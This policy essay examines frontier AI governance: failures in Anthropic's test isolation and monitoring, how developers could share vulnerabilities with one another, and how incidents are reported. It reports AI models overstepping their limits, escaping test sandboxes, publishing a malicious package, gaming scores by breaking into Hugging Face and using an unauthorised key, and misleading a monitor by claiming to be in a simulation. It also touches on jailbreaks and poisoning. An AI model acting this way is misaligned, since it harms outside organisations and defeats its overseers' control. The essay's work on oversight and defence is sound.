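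Two of the eight functions were clearly too weak. Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. This is hard to reconcile with the OECD's summary of the 2025 reports, including Anthropic's, which describes multi-layered safeguards and secure testing environments as common practice. That description may have been accurate for released models, which do have additional safeguards, but readers would not have guessed from it that some tests lacked them.

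The other weakness was in logging. The transcripts existed, but the company monitored only some high-risk evaluations, and in general automated systems reviewed just a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The four incidents involved seven runs in total. A company that reviewed a random 1% of its transcripts would have about a 7% chance of including any of the seven. Reviewing 10% would raise the chance to 52%, and the company would need to review about 35% to reach 95%. Even then, the reviewer would have to recognise what had happened. (These percentages are illustrations, not Anthropic's sampling rate.)

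Escalation may have failed too. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. According to his letter, the company had not addressed these questions in its earlier reply.

### What Anthropic changed

In a post on 31 August, Anthropic announced new controls but no new staff, because it had already moved most of the engineers before the July disclosures. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules.

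| Weakness | New control |
|---|---|
| One barrier between the model and the internet | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal tests; partners block internet access by default and check the configuration before every evaluation |
| Review of a sample, after the event | An automated monitor that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person; partners also monitor runs as they happen |
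| No clear boundaries in the instructions | Every prompt lists permitted targets and actions, and tells the model what it must not do |
| Little testing of the barrier itself | Before an evaluation, the model tries to escape under close supervision, with no internet access |
| Models that cannot finish an exercise look for another route | Partners confirm that each exercise has a solution |

Anthropic also extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its advanced agents. The rule about prompts matters because "you have no internet access" becomes false if someone leaves a connection open, whereas "do not access the internet" remains a valid instruction. The company thinks the false statement may have led its models to doubt that the systems they found were real.

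Anthropic tested its new blocking monitors on the behaviour seen in the incidents and reports that they catch it reliably. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event did less well, and would have missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model had repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation, and the monitor accepted its reasoning.

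Anthropic had made a similar mistake itself. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their account of what they believed. Developers therefore need investigators who can test a model's explanation, for instance by changing the evidence it sees and running it again. When Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

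All of these results come from the company whose controls are in question. Casar objected in September that nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurances without the logs. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR access to other transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

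### Preparing for an incident

The delay in finding these incidents is a reason to practise responding before one happens. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, warns that few organisations are ready to respond to AI failures. It runs tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented emergency. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting fake videos while a video with serious geopolitical consequences is in question.

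American agencies have been adapting their cybersecurity guidance to AI. The standards agency NIST has asked whether its guidance on incident response is sufficient for AI, and whether AI incidents are any different. Its examples range from misuse by criminals and foreign governments to malfunctions such as reward hacking. One of its two initial projects is to update response practices for attacks on AI systems. That would help a developer whose model weights had been stolen, but Anthropic's case was different because its own model was the intruder.

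On 1 May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the National Security Agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the National Law Review, the guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices. It advises organisations to anticipate risks and build in mitigations before they develop an agent, and to update their incident response and risk assessment procedures when they deploy one. The risks it covers include scope creep and agents that gain privileges they should not have.

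A developer could turn this advice into a drill. The scenario could begin at two in the morning, with an alert that a model under test has contacted a real company's server. Staff must work out who can end the run, how to preserve the logs, whether other runs use the same configuration, and who will call the company. The organisers record how long each step takes and repeat the exercise a few months later. The drill might reveal that nobody on duty knows how to end the run, which a policy document would not show.

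### When capacity becomes paperwork

Sceptics can reasonably object that developers will respond to all this by writing more documents. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* describes a study in which 40% of companies reported that a board or committee oversees their AI, but only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems. Many described governance in conceptual terms and gave less evidence of day-to-day controls. The sample is much broader than the developers of advanced AI, but for them too, a committee is easier to set up than a working control.

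Human approval can also become a formality. Mondaq's *Governing AI That Acts, Part 2* argues that people who click "approve" without the time, context or expertise to judge a decision are not really overseeing it, and that people naturally stop checking a system that is almost always right. The Anthropic reviewers who dismissed genuine warnings may have had a related problem, because by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. If a team can properly examine 50 environments a week but receives 80, it must either let 30 wait or examine all of them less carefully, and its records may not show that the reviews were less careful.

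Keeping records adds paperwork, but Anthropic could find its incidents only because it had kept the transcripts. A company that had kept none would probably still not know about its own incidents. Writing things down can also help staff understand their jobs. Several organisations told the OECD that preparing their Hiroshima reports had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams.

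The objection is a good reason to judge documents by what people did with them. An assessor might pick five warnings at random and ask what happened to each, or plant a harmless breach in a test environment and time the response. Managers should also compare the number of warnings with the hours available to review them. A company would find it harder to pass these checks with a well-written policy alone, though it could still pick a lenient assessor if the choice were its own.

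### What a small developer can reasonably do

Many of the smaller developers that Bogen and colleagues studied described their testing and risk assessment in detail but wrote little about governance. The researchers suggest that limited resources and less mature processes may explain this. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* notes that large groups already have teams for compliance and risk management, while small firms generally do not. But Bogen and colleagues' sample included few small organisations. Of the 24 organisations, 18 had at least 250 employees and only three had fewer than ten.

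A small company's short answer about its governance may be accurate. In a company of six, the person who runs the tests may sit next to the person who decides on the release, and a committee would add little. The main difficulty is that one person may do both jobs. A founder who has promised investors a launch date is badly placed to judge whether a worrying test result should delay it.

Small companies also pay proportionately more for each function. One full-time safety tester is 10% of the staff at a company of ten and 0.05% at a company of 2,000. Codes should allow for this, but they should base their requirements first on what a company builds. A small company that trains a model with dangerous capabilities creates the same danger as a large one. It needs all eight functions, but it can hire outside testers or rent secure computing if it lacks its own. If it still cannot control the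 risk, it should not release the model, as the Seoul commitments already require of their signatories.

A company that builds an application on another developer's model is in a different position. Bogen and colleagues found that such firms often have limited visibility into their suppliers, so they struggle to answer questions about training data or risk mitigation. The 2026 questionnaire makes some allowance for this by asking model developers, application developers and deployers different questions. A reasonable minimum for a small application developer would be:

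- a named person who can switch the product off, and a deputy;
- a list of the tools, accounts and data that each agent can reach;
- a test environment with no connection to customers' systems;
- logs that someone reviews regularly and keeps long enough to investigate a late discovery;
- a yearly check by somebody who does not work on the product, such as an outside adviser.

One micro-enterprise in the OECD's 2026 round already does something like the second item. It assesses which connectors and tools each AI product can reach, and what the product could do without human action. A company that size could probably record all five items in a few pages. Bogen and colleagues warn that demanding too much detail may discourage smaller companies from taking part. A long questionnaire would also take time away from the testing these companies seem to do well.

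## Getting competing developers to share vulnerabilities

A developer learns about vulnerabilities mainly from its own models, but its competitors' models often have the same flaws. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of openly available models also worked on several commercial chatbots. A developer that discovers such an attack can fix its own model and keep quiet, or it can warn its competitors.

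Voluntary codes ask AI developers to warn their competitors about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, ideally before anyone has been harmed. This information sharing is an ongoing exchange, whereas incident reporting is a formal notice after the event. It is an unusual thing to ask of a business, because its rivals benefit most from the warnings.

### What a developer has to trust

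Suppose a developer finds that a certain prompt makes its customer-service model reveal other customers' records. Before telling its competitors, it will want to know that they won't exploit the information. They are unlikely to attack the model, but their sales staff could mention the flaw to a hospital choosing between suppliers.

The developer also has to believe that its competitors will share in return. A competitor could accept every warning and contribute nothing, and it would be hard to prove that the competitor had found any vulnerabilities to share.

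Finally, the developer has to trust the state and the organisation that runs the channel. That organisation might leak the report or favour its largest funder. A regulator might open an investigation because of the report, and a customer's lawyer might present it as proof that the developer knew about the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges most of this. The Forum, the industry association whose members did well in the White House study, warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

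A contract can limit what rivals do with a vulnerability report, and legislation can limit what regulators and courts do with it. But neither gives a developer a reason to contribute. It has one only if it values the exchange enough to want to keep it going.

### What economists learned from computer security

Economists studied this problem two decades ago, when the American government was encouraging companies to share information about attacks on their computers. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled firms that each decide how much to spend on security. When firms share information, each one does not have to discover everything itself, so it can reach a given level of security more cheaply and spends less than it would alone. Security may still improve overall, under conditions the model specifies. But each firm does best by using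 what the others send and contributing nothing. If they all do that, the industry invests too little, so Gordon and colleagues concluded that sharing needs an additional incentive.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) added competition for customers and got a more hopeful result. In its model, sharing security information and spending on security reinforce each other. Sharing is also more valuable when the firms' products are closer substitutes, and larger firms gain more from it. This is encouraging for AI, where a few large companies sell fairly similar chatbots.

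The disagreement about spending matters in practice. If six developers each have 50 safety testers, and each cuts its team to 40 because it expects to hear about flaws from the others, together they have 240 testers instead of 300. Those testers might still find more flaws if they divide up the work, but they will find fewer if they all look in the same places. Anyone running a channel should therefore track whether its members cut back on their own testing.

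Both models also cover only attacks on a firm's own systems, where the firm bears much of the loss. If an AI model helps somebody make a weapon, most of the loss falls on people with no connection to the developer. A warning is then worth more to society than to the company that receives it, so developers would probably share too little even if they trusted one another completely.

### When sharing lasts

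A repeated game can model reciprocity between two developers. Each discovers one flaw per round, say every three months. A developer that shares its discovery gives up *k*, which covers staff time, legal risk and any lost advantage, and the other developer gains *b*. If both share, each gains a net *b* − *k* per round. A developer that withholds its discovery avoids losing *k*, but with probability *q* its partner notices and ends the exchange for good.

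Let *δ* be the weight that a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower if the developer is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. The future of a working exchange is then worth *δ*(*b* − *k*)/(1 − *δ*), and withholding once puts that sum at risk with probability *q*. A self-interested developer keeps sharing if

*qδ*(*b* − *k*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *k*, which rearranges to *δ* ≥ *k*/(*k* + (*b* − *k*)*q*).

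With *b* = 10, *k* = 4 and *δ* = 0.7, continuing the exchange is worth 14 to the developer. If the partner always notices withholding, the developer saves 4 by withholding but loses 14, so it shares. If the partner notices only a quarter of the time, the expected loss is 3.5, which is less than the 4 saved, so the developer withholds.

| Situation | Lowest *δ* that sustains sharing if *q* = 1 | If *q* = 0.25 |
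|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case: *b* = 10, *k* = 4 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Legal or commercial fears raise *k* to 7 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| A developer that learns little from its partner: *b* = 5, *k* = 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Trust between developers therefore depends partly on monitoring. A developer that is willing to reciprocate can still give up on the exchange because it cannot tell whether its partner is reciprocating. Fear of rivals, regulators and lawsuits also matters because it raises *k*. The strongest developers may be the hardest to keep in the exchange, because they already know most of what the others could tell them.

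The game assumes that both developers always have something to share, that its value never changes, and that neither shares out of conviction. It also assumes that a developer ends the exchange for good if its partner withholds something, although in practice it might prefer to complain and carry on. Probably the least realistic assumption is that a developer never mistakes a lack of findings for withholding, since testers sometimes find nothing. If an honest developer faces a 5% chance per round that its partner wrongly ends the exchange, the required *δ* in the ordinary case with *q* = 0.25 rises from 0.73 to 0.8.

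Partners can discover in several ways that a developer has withheld a flaw. A host can compare its dated receipts with the developer's log of confirmed flaws, if the developer lets someone see the log. A flaw may become public, along with evidence that its discoverer had known about it for months. Staff also move between these companies and talk, so *q* may be higher than the formal arrangements alone would make it.

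The assumption about future rounds is more troubling. A developer that expects to pull decisively ahead within a year, or to run out of money, has little reason to care about the exchange two years from now, so sharing is likely to break down when competition is fiercest.

### Choices in designing a channel

Whoever sets up a channel has to settle at least six matters, each of which involves a compromise.

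| Choice | Danger on one side | Danger on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A broad channel fills up with trivial reports | A narrow one has no place for a new kind of danger |
| Membership | Every extra recipient could leak or misuse a report | Developers outside the channel stay exposed |
| Host | Outsiders may distrust a host that the industry pays for | Members may distrust a host that can punish them |
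| Confidentiality | Secrecy can conceal an idle channel | Publicity can give attackers instructions |
| Anonymity | Nobody can tell who is contributing | Named developers hold back embarrassing findings |
| Onward use | Rivals exploit reports commercially | Recipients cannot warn their own suppliers and customers |

In a group of six, a developer that shares one finding receives five, so *b* is 50 rather than 10. If sharing still costs 4, the *δ* required at *q* = 0.25 falls from 0.73 to 0.26. But if each recipient adds the same risk, the cost rises to 20 and the threshold returns to 0.73. Adding members therefore helps only if telling five rivals is less than five times as risky as telling one.

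Anonymity makes people more candid, but it also reduces *q*, because members cannot see who has stopped contributing. As a compromise, the host could know who sent each report and tell members only whether everyone has contributed that year. Anonymity will not be very secure in a group of six anyway, since a technical description of a flaw often reveals whose model has it.

The choice of who hosts vulnerability reports depends on whom the developers fear most. A government agency can protect secrets, but developers may worry that it will pass their reports to enforcement officials. In September 2026, three of the largest developers were planning their own institution. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that they had modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. FINRA works under a federal regulator, whereas The Information's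 *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a body without government oversight. Its founders might trust such a body with sensitive reports, but smaller competitors would have reason to hesitate.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The most important channel between advanced AI developers is the agreement that every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories of information:

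- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which somebody tampers with the material a model learns from;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and the people behind those attempts;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

Only Forum members can take part. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that there were six members as of June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum also wants to try sharing with other developers of advanced AI.

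The agreement lets members use shared information for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security. A member that receives a jailbreak may use it to test its own model, improve its safeguards or prepare for an attack, but not to win customers. This is a sensible answer to the fear that rivals will exploit a disclosure, though one permitted purpose, "safety-specific" model development, is harder to police than the others. It includes, for example, generating training data that corrects a known weakness. Engineers who learn how a rival solved a safety problem may find that the same idea improves their product, and they cannot forget it when they return to ordinary work.

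The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 report on the first year, states that members had shared all three kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to produce guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. In May, it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

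These statements come from the organisation that runs the channel, and they contain no figures or cases. They do not show how many reports members sent, whether all six contributed, how long developers waited before sharing, or which safeguards changed as a result. It is also unclear from the Forum's descriptions whether members must share a serious finding or can choose whether to do so. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear, and the progress report did not clarify them.

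The lack of detail also affects the White House scores, which credited companies with sharing information largely because they belonged to the Forum. The evidence for those scores ended three months before the members signed their agreement. The Forum describes its earlier efforts as "preliminary briefings" for researchers at other companies on lessons from members' publications, including Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. These briefings were useful, but they were much less than a working exchange of confidential information.

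The Forum could publish more without helping attackers. Once a year it might publish how many reports it received in each category, how many members contributed, the typical delay between discovery and sharing, and how many reports led to a fix. With only six members, it might have to approximate some of these figures to avoid identifying anyone, but they would still show how much members use the channel.

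It would be interesting to know what members shared through the channel before the summer of 2026. If OpenAI had privately warned the other members about the unauthorised communication that its team saw in late May, Anthropic might have reviewed its own tests two months earlier. But OpenAI could have given that warning only if its managers had understood what the team saw.

### The exchange on model copying

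The best-documented use of the Forum concerns a different problem, adversarial distillation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* carried a report in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to detect it. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. It is adversarial when the developer does this without permission and in breach of the teacher's terms of service. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

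This shows that fierce competitors can cooperate, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. All three companies want to stop the copying, which American officials believe costs the country's AI developers billions of dollars a year. A company that reports a suspicious group of accounts is describing somebody else's misconduct, so it loses little by sharing. Stopping the copying may also improve safety, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Still, cooperation against a common competitor is weak evidence that the companies would tell each other about embarrassing defects in their own products.

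Even here, where every company wanted the exchange, they shared only a limited amount because they were unsure what competition law allowed. Such legal doubts are likely to be a greater obstacle when companies are reluctant to share.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The incidents of July 2026 led to a second, much broader proposal. That month Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that develops AI security tools. On 4 August the alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the companies that drafted it. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, took over stewardship of the alliance in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

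SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and recommend controls to prevent them. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the draft terms. Members would report any case where an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation or breaches confidential information. They would also report a system that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. They would have to preserve the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions it held.

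| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, where security, legal and investigative limits allow |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

The draft is far easier to check than the White House promise to "work toward" sharing information. It would also require members to report an incident even if the model believed it was in a simulation, an excuse that had confused Anthropic's own investigators. But no deadline would have helped during the months when Anthropic had not noticed its incidents, so SAFE would depend on developers' own logging and review.

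Near misses may be the most useful incidents for developers to share. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that successful attacks make the news, but nobody hears about an agent that tests a boundary and fails. Other companies running similar agents would want to know about these attempts. Krell also points out that when a model uses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue, because the failure lies in how the model behaves and may not happen the same way twice.

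SAFE's main weakness is its membership. The alliance has more than 100 members, including Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, but Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were absent in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). The exchange therefore lacked both of the developers whose models had prompted it. When a questioner suggested that members might not want to share with rivals, Mark Weatherford of Nvidia replied that success depended on the participants and pointed to their number. That number is not very reassuring, because little could be learned about the White House signatories from their membership of a large consortium.

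SAFE was also still a draft proposal in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invited comments on it. Its design is good to borrow from, but it has no track record yet.

SAFE was inspired by NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others confidentially report hazards and mistakes. NASA is not the aviation regulator, and it removes names before adding a report to its database. The regulator generally imposes no penalty on a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. Separate investigators use flight recorders to examine crashes. SAFE would ask companies for both candid reports and the detailed records that an accident investigator would want. Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those who come forward. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* notes that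 a claimant's lawyer could demand the preserved records in a lawsuit.

Full immunity would go too far, because people harmed by an AI system need those records too. A better rule would protect the report but not the underlying facts. A court could still order a developer to hand over its logs, but nobody could use the developer's report to SAFE as an admission of fault. Reporting would then leave the developer no worse off, which is enough to preserve the incentive to report.

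### Competition law

Competition authorities are suspicious when rivals exchange information, because rivals can use it to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Ordinary security warnings carry little of this risk. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans.

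Some AI safety information resembles business plans. Telling rivals "this prompt defeats our safeguards, and here is the fix" should be fairly safe. But telling them "our next model has dangerous cyber abilities, so we will hold it back until March" reveals a product's strengths and its launch date. If the rivals then agree to delay their own models too, they have jointly restricted output, even if they have good reasons. In the exchange on model copying, companies that share information about suspicious customers could also appear to be agreeing on whom to refuse.

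In June 2026, Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what developers may share under antitrust and export control law, and said clarity on distillation would be especially valuable. Such guidance would help his organization's members as well as small developers that cannot afford a year of legal work before their first exchange. It could list the kinds of technical information that companies may share and exclude prices, customers and release dates. Companies that wanted to discuss jointly delaying a release would need separate permission.

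### The uncertain protection for cyber information

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already removes some of these obstacles for cybersecurity. It protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share signs of an attack, or ways to defend against it, for cybersecurity purposes. Riley notes in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the act covers sharing between private companies as well as with the federal government. It also contains an antitrust exemption for such exchanges.

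Congress gave the law a ten-year term that ended on 30 September 2025. It has since lapsed twice, and as of November its latest extension was due to end on 11 December 2026 (Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026)). The House of Representatives had passed a defence bill that would renew the law until 2035, and 35 business associations urged Congress to keep that provision (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chaired the responsible committee, wanted any long renewal to include a provision on speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)).

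Legal protection that lapses every few months is much less useful than permanent protection. An engineer who finds a flaw should not have to check whether the law is in force. In the game, an unreliable law raises *k* even while it applies, because lawyers will insist on reviewing each disclosure.

Renewing the law would also solve only part of the problem for AI. A method of stealing model weights fits the law's definition of a cyber threat fairly well. A test result showing that a model can help design a pathogen probably does not, although it clearly falls within the Forum's category of capabilities of concern. The House bill would add a definition of AI and address AI tools used for cybersecurity, but these changes would not obviously cover biological risks or a model's tendency to deceive its operators.

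Developers that share information with the government also worry that journalists or competitors might obtain it through a public records request. Meserole asked for clarity on this too. Without it, a developer briefing officials about an unreleased model may well stick to generalities.

### What sector sharing centres can teach

Banks, power companies and firms in other industries exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). A 1998 presidential directive encouraged American industries to set them up, and the financial sector opened one in 1999. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI.

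Their long survival suggests that competitors can keep an exchange going, at least when they face the same attackers, but it is weak evidence that the exchanges are useful. Some companies may join to receive warnings and rarely send any, as Gordon and colleagues would predict, and confidentiality makes this hard for outsiders to check.

In 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that participation in the government's own automated exchange of cyber warnings had fallen sharply since 2020. An earlier review from the same office had found that warnings often lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. The Forum seems to have learned from these problems. It warned against "low-value noise" in its May brief and has kept its own categories narrow.

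An AI centre would also differ from a banking one because a developer that reports a jailbreak reveals a defect in its own product, while a bank that reports a fraudulent email campaign reveals what criminals are doing. The ISAC model therefore suits reports of theft and copying better than reports of dangerous model behaviour, which developers need stronger protection to share.

Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than create new ones, because building on established relationships is faster. He runs one of those channels, the Forum, so he has a stake in this, but his argument is reasonable. It is weaker for developers outside the Forum. A new centre could serve them alongside the Forum's smaller exchange, if the two could pass warnings to each other.

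### Protecting outside researchers

Outside researchers find many of the flaws in AI systems. Testing a chatbot's safeguards may break its terms of service, so these researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) therefore calls on developers to promise legal protection and continued access to researchers who test in good faith.

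HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, introduced a standard promise of this type in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, organisations that adopt it recognise good-faith AI research as authorised. They agree to take no legal action over it, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support the researcher if somebody else brings a claim over it.

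The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If a researcher finds a jailbreak and wants to test it on five companies' models, but only three of the companies have adopted the safe harbour, the researcher must either take a legal risk with the other two or leave their models untested. Flaws that several models share most need testing across companies, so a voluntary code could usefully require all signatories to offer the same protection.

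A safe harbour does not oblige a developer to fix the flaw or tell anyone else about it. The researcher can publish, but that may help attackers if other models remain vulnerable. A better arrangement would let the researcher ask the developer to pass the report to its forum and confirm that it had done so. The confirmation would also raise *q*, because someone outside the group would then know that the developer had something to share.

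Developers can publish some findings themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI began disclosing cases of misaligned behaviour more quickly, even before fully fixing them. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes six, including one in which a model found an exposed access key and used it without authorisation. OpenAI said such examples could help other developers find similar problems. Publication reaches every developer, including those outside any information-sharing group, and does not depend on reciprocity. It suits unexpected behaviour better than working attacks, which criminals could also use.

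### Can sharing speed up a race?

A developer that warns its rivals about a dangerous capability also reveals progress. If it reports that a model can now find and exploit software flaws unaided, rivals learn that this is achievable and that they are behind. They may respond by improving their safeguards or by working faster, and could easily do both.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first transformative AI, each of which can go faster by neglecting safety. They were surprised to find that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is just behind the leader has a strong reason to neglect safety, because it has more to gain from taking a particular risk than a team that is unsure of its position.

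The model is deliberately simple. In it, the winner takes everything and the teams never learn anything from each other that would make their systems safer. It therefore gives a reason for caution about sharing capabilities, but not about sharing vulnerabilities. Developers also learn much about their rivals from released products and published test scores, so a private warning may add little to what rivals know once a system is on sale. A warning reveals more before release, which is also when Pistillo and Stix think warnings about danger are most useful, and this conflict is hard to avoid.

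Developers can warn rivals about a dangerous ability while revealing less about the model that has it. They might share a test for the ability and a description of safeguards that work, but leave out how they trained the model, how large it is and when they plan to release it. They could give a fuller account to a government institute that does not compete with any developer. Rivals can still infer from the test that some model has passed it, but they learn much less from that than from a training method.

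Safety information can also speed up development directly. A technique that stops a model from cheating on its training tasks makes the model more reliable and easier to sell. Withholding such techniques from a rival would usually be a mistake, because the rival's model would be less useful and less safe, and the rival might release it anyway. The objection that sharing speeds up development is much stronger for details of new capabilities, and outsiders have the most reason to ask what members exchange under that part of the Forum's agreement.

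### A promise that depends on rivals

Some developers have responded to competition by changing what they promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

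There is a reasonable case for this change. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, it may lose customers and influence without making the world any safer. A company may also eventually break a promise that becomes ruinous when competitors ignore it, and Anthropic at least announced the condition in advance. The company still paused some work after the change, freezing updates to its training environments that April. But freezing one part of training for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development altogether.

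The new condition is much harder for outsiders to check. They would need to know how capable Anthropic's unreleased models are, how capable its rivals' are, and what size of lead counts as significant. Developers guard most of this information closely, and competition law may discourage them from exchanging it. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to judge its lead small.

A developer that promises to pause if its competitors do gives them a reason to pause, since it will then pause too, but a promise to pause if it is well ahead gives them no such reason. If several developers made the second promise while they were roughly level, none of them would have to stop, however dangerous their models became. Reciprocal promises could work better, provided that each developer could see whether the others had kept theirs, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised companies in September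 for saying that they would be responsible only if others were.

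## Reporting incidents to governments and affected organisations

Developers share information about vulnerabilities with one another to prevent harm. Once a model has broken into another organisation's system, that organisation needs to know, and a government may too. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argued that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are separate activities, and that rules which confuse them work badly. All three took place after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

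| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, usually before any harm | After an event that meets a definition, within a set time | As soon as somebody identifies the incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | From the developer outwards | Depends on who can contain the damage |
| Recipients | Other developers, researchers, governments | Authorities and affected organisations | Internal teams, affected organisations, outside specialists |
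| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Hugging Face example | OpenAI published early findings to help defenders | OpenAI notified EU authorities | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion |

The Forum's definition of incident reporting covers only notices to government. It should also cover notices to affected organisations, because they are usually the ones who have to fix something.

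### The Hugging Face attack

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, the models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for data that would raise their score. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and OpenAI had weakened their safeguards for the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first. OpenAI confirmed the following week, on 21 July, that its models were responsible, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* (2026).

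The outside organisations METR and Redwood Research then investigated and both published reports in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation* found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked.

Investigations like these can establish much about what the agents did, but OpenAI took part voluntarily, and an investigator without legal powers cannot demand more records or prove that the company has handed over all the relevant ones. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, concludes that the investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

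### What counts as an incident

A reporter must first decide whether an event counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. It found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and the definitions in existing laws are generally narrower than its own.

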